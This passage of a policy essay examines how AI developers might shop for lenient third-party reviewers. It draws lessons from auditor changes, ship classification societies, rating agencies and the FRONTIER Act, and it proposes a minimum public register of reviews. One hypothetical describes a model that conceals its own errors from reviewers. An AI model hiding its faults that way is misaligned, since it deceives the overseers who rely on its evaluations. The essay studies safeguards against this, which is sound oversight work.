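The same duty applies when a regulator removes the auditor. In May 2024 the SEC barred the audit firm BF Borgers for fraudulently claiming that its audits met professional standards. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) told Borgers' clients to report the firm's dismissal or resignation within four business days, and to have another firm audit every year covered by their future annual reports. If an AI reviewer lost its licence, customers would need to know just as quickly which models it had passed.

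A change of auditor is a useful warning sign. *Data Points*, published by the PCAOB, the board that oversees American auditors, covers 2005 to 2024. On average, 29% of companies that had to reissue their accounts because of a serious error had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of all companies in a typical year, so a company that has just changed auditor is about 2.6 times as likely as the average company to reissue its accounts. This doesn't show that the companies were shopping for a lenient auditor, because a company in trouble may lose its auditor, and a good new auditor may find the old one's mistakes.

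The reasons that companies give are much less useful. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied about 1,400 dismissals and found that disclosed disagreements and other auditor concerns did not help predict which companies would restate their accounts, but the date of the dismissal did. Companies that fired their auditor after the second quarter of the year were roughly 40% more likely to restate later. These late dismissals were no more likely than early ones to come with a disclosed dispute, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*. Auditors and clients may keep arguments from reaching the point where they would have to report them. The SEC has rewritten its disclosure rule several times without solving this. Burks and Stevens suggest that regulators should instead ask about the reasons for a change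 when they inspect audit firms.

An older study, *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change*, is more encouraging. It examined 802 auditor changes between 1991 and 1997. After changes that companies attributed to a disagreement or to fees, share prices responded less to unexpected profits or losses, as if investors trusted the accounts less. They responded more after changes attributed to the quality of the auditor's service. So investors seem to have learned something from the reasons companies gave, even if those reasons are a poor guide to restatements.

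None of this has stopped opinion shopping. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found from SEC filings that after switching auditors, companies made more and larger discretionary changes to their accounting estimates to raise profits. Companies that did so were also more likely to restate their accounts later.

Public records at least help outsiders look for shopping. Choi, a researcher on a study described by the American Accounting Association, says regulators and sophisticated investors can use the study's statistical model to identify companies that switched auditors after shopping. AI has so few reviews that people could instead investigate each change of reviewer individually.

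The evidence from auditing supports recording dates rather than explanations when an AI developer dismisses a reviewer. A developer can describe any dismissal as a change of priorities, but it is harder to explain away a record showing that the reviewer lost the contract two days after delivering its first findings.

### Findings passed to the next reviewer

Shipping has a stronger rule. Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships and certify that they meet safety standards. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so an owner facing an expensive repair has a reason to look for a more lenient one. When a ship changes societies, the rules of the main international association of societies and European Union law require the old society to tell the new one about overdue inspections and repairs. The new society can't issue its full certificate until the owner has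 dealt with these. The EU adopted its version after the tanker *Erika*, which had changed societies the year before, broke up off Brittany in 1999.

The effect of the rule is hard to measure because European governments tightened port inspections at about the same time. An owner can also move to a society outside the association if the country where the ship is registered accepts it. But switching between member societies no longer gets an owner out of a repair that the old society has already demanded, although the new one might be more lenient in future.

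An AI version of the shipping rule could attach a list of unresolved faults to the model, and a new reviewer could not issue a clean report until the developer had fixed them. That rule alone would give the first reviewer a veto, which seems too strict because honest reviewers often disagree about models. The new reviewer should also be able to clear a fault by publishing its reasons for thinking the first reviewer was wrong.

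Under the PCAOB's *AS 2610*, a new auditor must speak to the old one before accepting the job. It asks about the honesty of the company's managers, any disagreements with them, what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, and why the old auditor thinks the company is changing auditors. The old auditor should answer promptly and fully, or say that its answer is limited. Both auditors need the company's permission to talk. If the company refuses, the new auditor must ask why and consider whether to take the work. The SEC's *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), a version of the disclosure rule for small companies, also required the company to say whether it had let the old auditor answer fully.

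AI reviewers have no such standard, and their contracts may forbid them to talk to their successors. Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies can use nondisclosure agreements to hide findings. Suppose a reviewer under confidentiality terms like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol finds that a model conceals its own errors, and the developer replaces that reviewer. Unless the contract makes an exception, the first reviewer can't tell the second what to look for. An exception for successors who agree to the same confidentiality terms would do the developer little harm, since the successor will see much of the same material.

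### Reports that reach a regulator directly

SEC Rule 17g-5 covers ratings of structured debt, such as CDOs. A bank that gives information to the rating agency it has hired must post the same information at the same time on a password-protected website for rival agencies. A rival can then publish its own rating without the bank's cooperation. This should make the hired agency more careful, and a bank gains less by refusing to hire a strict one.

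Rivals seem to have published very few ratings this way, although some have criticised deals they were not hired to rate. A rival is not paid for its analysis, and if it uses the website for ten or more products in a year, it has to rate at least a tenth of them. Giving a second AI reviewer the first one's material might likewise achieve little unless somebody paid for the second review.

The FRONTIER Act would send reports to an official instead of a competitor. At least once every six months, a licensed reviewer, or IVO, would submit a report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the reviewer what it was doing about any problems, and the reviewer would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy and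 send the Under Secretary its own response. If the reviewer later realised that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer.

Under these rules, a developer could not withhold a finished report or argue for a milder version before officials had seen the original, though it might still argue over a draft. The bill's separate audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies give less protection, because the auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish it and pass it on.

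The bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, so the public would depend on the redacted copies and see less than the regulator. Federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether it was justified.

The section on IVOs also doesn't address a developer's reasons for replacing one. A developer that expected a bad report in the sixth month could end the contract in the fifth. The outgoing reviewer would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it had found an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would have no clear duty to report lesser problems. It would have to keep its reports and supporting material for five years, but that might not cover notes from an unfinished assessment. Congress could close most of this gap by requiring a departing reviewer to send the developer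 and the Under Secretary an account of its findings so far.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this could catch a reviewer that had been too lenient. But the clause does not require a different reviewer. The original reviewer might confirm its own result, or the developer might choose another lenient one. The wording seems to let officials give the order directly to an IVO, so they could select the second reviewer themselves. They might start with developers that had just changed reviewer, since a change is a useful warning in auditing.

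### What sharing would cost

Developers might commission fewer reviews if a register recorded every failure. Suppose a developer privately hires three reviewers while training a model, and each has an independent 60% chance of finding a fault. Together they have a 94% chance of finding it. If the developer feared publicity and hired only one reviewer, the chance would fall to 60%, and the register would have made the model less safe.

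The register could avoid some of this by letting a developer mark a review as exploratory. The developer would have to do this before the review began, since otherwise it could call every failure exploratory afterwards. It could learn from an exploratory review but could not cite it as evidence that the model was safe. The register would still have to count these reviews, because otherwise a developer could use them to find a lenient reviewer and then hire them for the official assessment.

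A register might also lead developers to tell reviewers less. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, discusses reports whose conclusions rest on private facts they omit. Such reports let the public benefit from evidence that a company would never publish. He thinks making companies easy to compare puts pressure on them to behave better, but also gives them more reason to withhold private information from the reviewer. He notes that METR deliberately made comparisons very difficult in its report on several developers' models. Even a register without scores would allow some comparison, so developers would probably give reviewers somewhat less access.

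Reviewers who read each other's work may also stop testing independently. Suppose two reviewers each have a 40% chance of missing a fault. If they work separately, both will miss it 16% of the time. If the second adopts the first's conclusion half the time, both will miss it 28% of the time. The rating agencies' agreement on CDOs shows how much two reports can converge when each side knows what the other thinks. The PCAOB forbids a new auditor from basing its opinion on its predecessor's work, but AI reviewers could go further. Before accepting the job, a new reviewer could learn why its predecessor left. It could then run its own first tests before reading the earlier findings.

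A record of reviews can reveal sensitive information even if it leaves out hazardous details and trade secrets. Competitors could use the dates of reviews to work out when a launch was coming, and readers might infer something about what a model can do if its developer suddenly stopped a biology review. Delaying publication would help more with the first problem than with the second.

Sharing information between competitors may also break competition law. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is useful when a weakness in one company's model may exist in another's, but outsiders still do not learn about rejected reviews. If members also shared information about reviewers, they could easily end up avoiding the same strict ones, which would be worse than each company seeking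 a lenient reviewer on its own and might be an illegal boycott. Reviewers who jointly refused to work on poor terms could face a similar legal problem. Developers and reviewers should therefore each report to an independent body, not to one another.

### The minimum record

The register could expose most shopping without containing any test questions, model outputs or descriptions of dangerous capabilities.

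| What to record | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| The developer, the reviewer, the broad subject, and whether the review is exploratory | Reviews that the developer never mentions |
| A code identifying the exact model and safeguards | Several versions sent for testing, or changes made after it |
| The agreed time and access, and any later changes | A developer narrowing the review after it has started |
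| The date on which the developer first saw findings | A dismissal that follows bad news |
| The date the review ended, and who ended it | A replaced reviewer |
| The outcome: serious concern, no serious concern, or no conclusion | Failures behind a published pass |
| Whether a public report exists | Selective publication |

The code could be a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Two reviewers could compare hashes to check whether they had tested the same model, without revealing anything about how it works.

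A review should be registered before the reviewer first gets access to the model or to unpublished results. If reviews were registered only after a contract was signed, a developer could give several reviewers a quick look and sign only with the least worried. The developer and the reviewer should file separately, much as a listed company and its former auditor give separate accounts when the company changes auditors. The oversight body would see each entry immediately, and the public would see it when the developer released the model, or after a fixed period such as six months if the model stayed inside the company.

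For example, suppose a reviewer starts a cybersecurity assessment on 1 March and shows the developer its first findings on the 10th. The developer ends the contract on the 12th. A second reviewer starts on the 14th, tests a model with the same code and reports no serious concern on the 21st. The developer might have had a good reason for ending the contract, such as a security lapse by the first reviewer. If information about both reviews were shared, a customer who would otherwise see only the second report would know about the first review and could ask about it.

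Someone would also have to decide how to treat missing outcomes. Buck says anyone who grades developers faces the same problem. If graders make their best guess when a company withholds information, a company with something to hide gains by staying silent. If they assume the worst, the grades become less accurate and easier to dismiss. He says some staff at Google DeepMind found AI Lab Watch's ratings less credible after it marked Google down on security for disclosing little. The register could avoid guessing by showing "outcome withheld by the developer".

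The register would not expose a developer that picked a lenient reviewer at the start and stayed with it, because the developer's record would show a single completed review. Over several years, readers could at least see how often each reviewer had reported a serious concern, though they would have to account for some reviewers getting safer models than others.

Reviewers could start publishing lists of the reviews they have begun and how each one ended without waiting for a new law. Apollo's list of past work already includes its refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6. To list every review, reviewers would need a contract clause allowing them to disclose that the review took place, when it ended and who ended it, even if all their findings stayed confidential.
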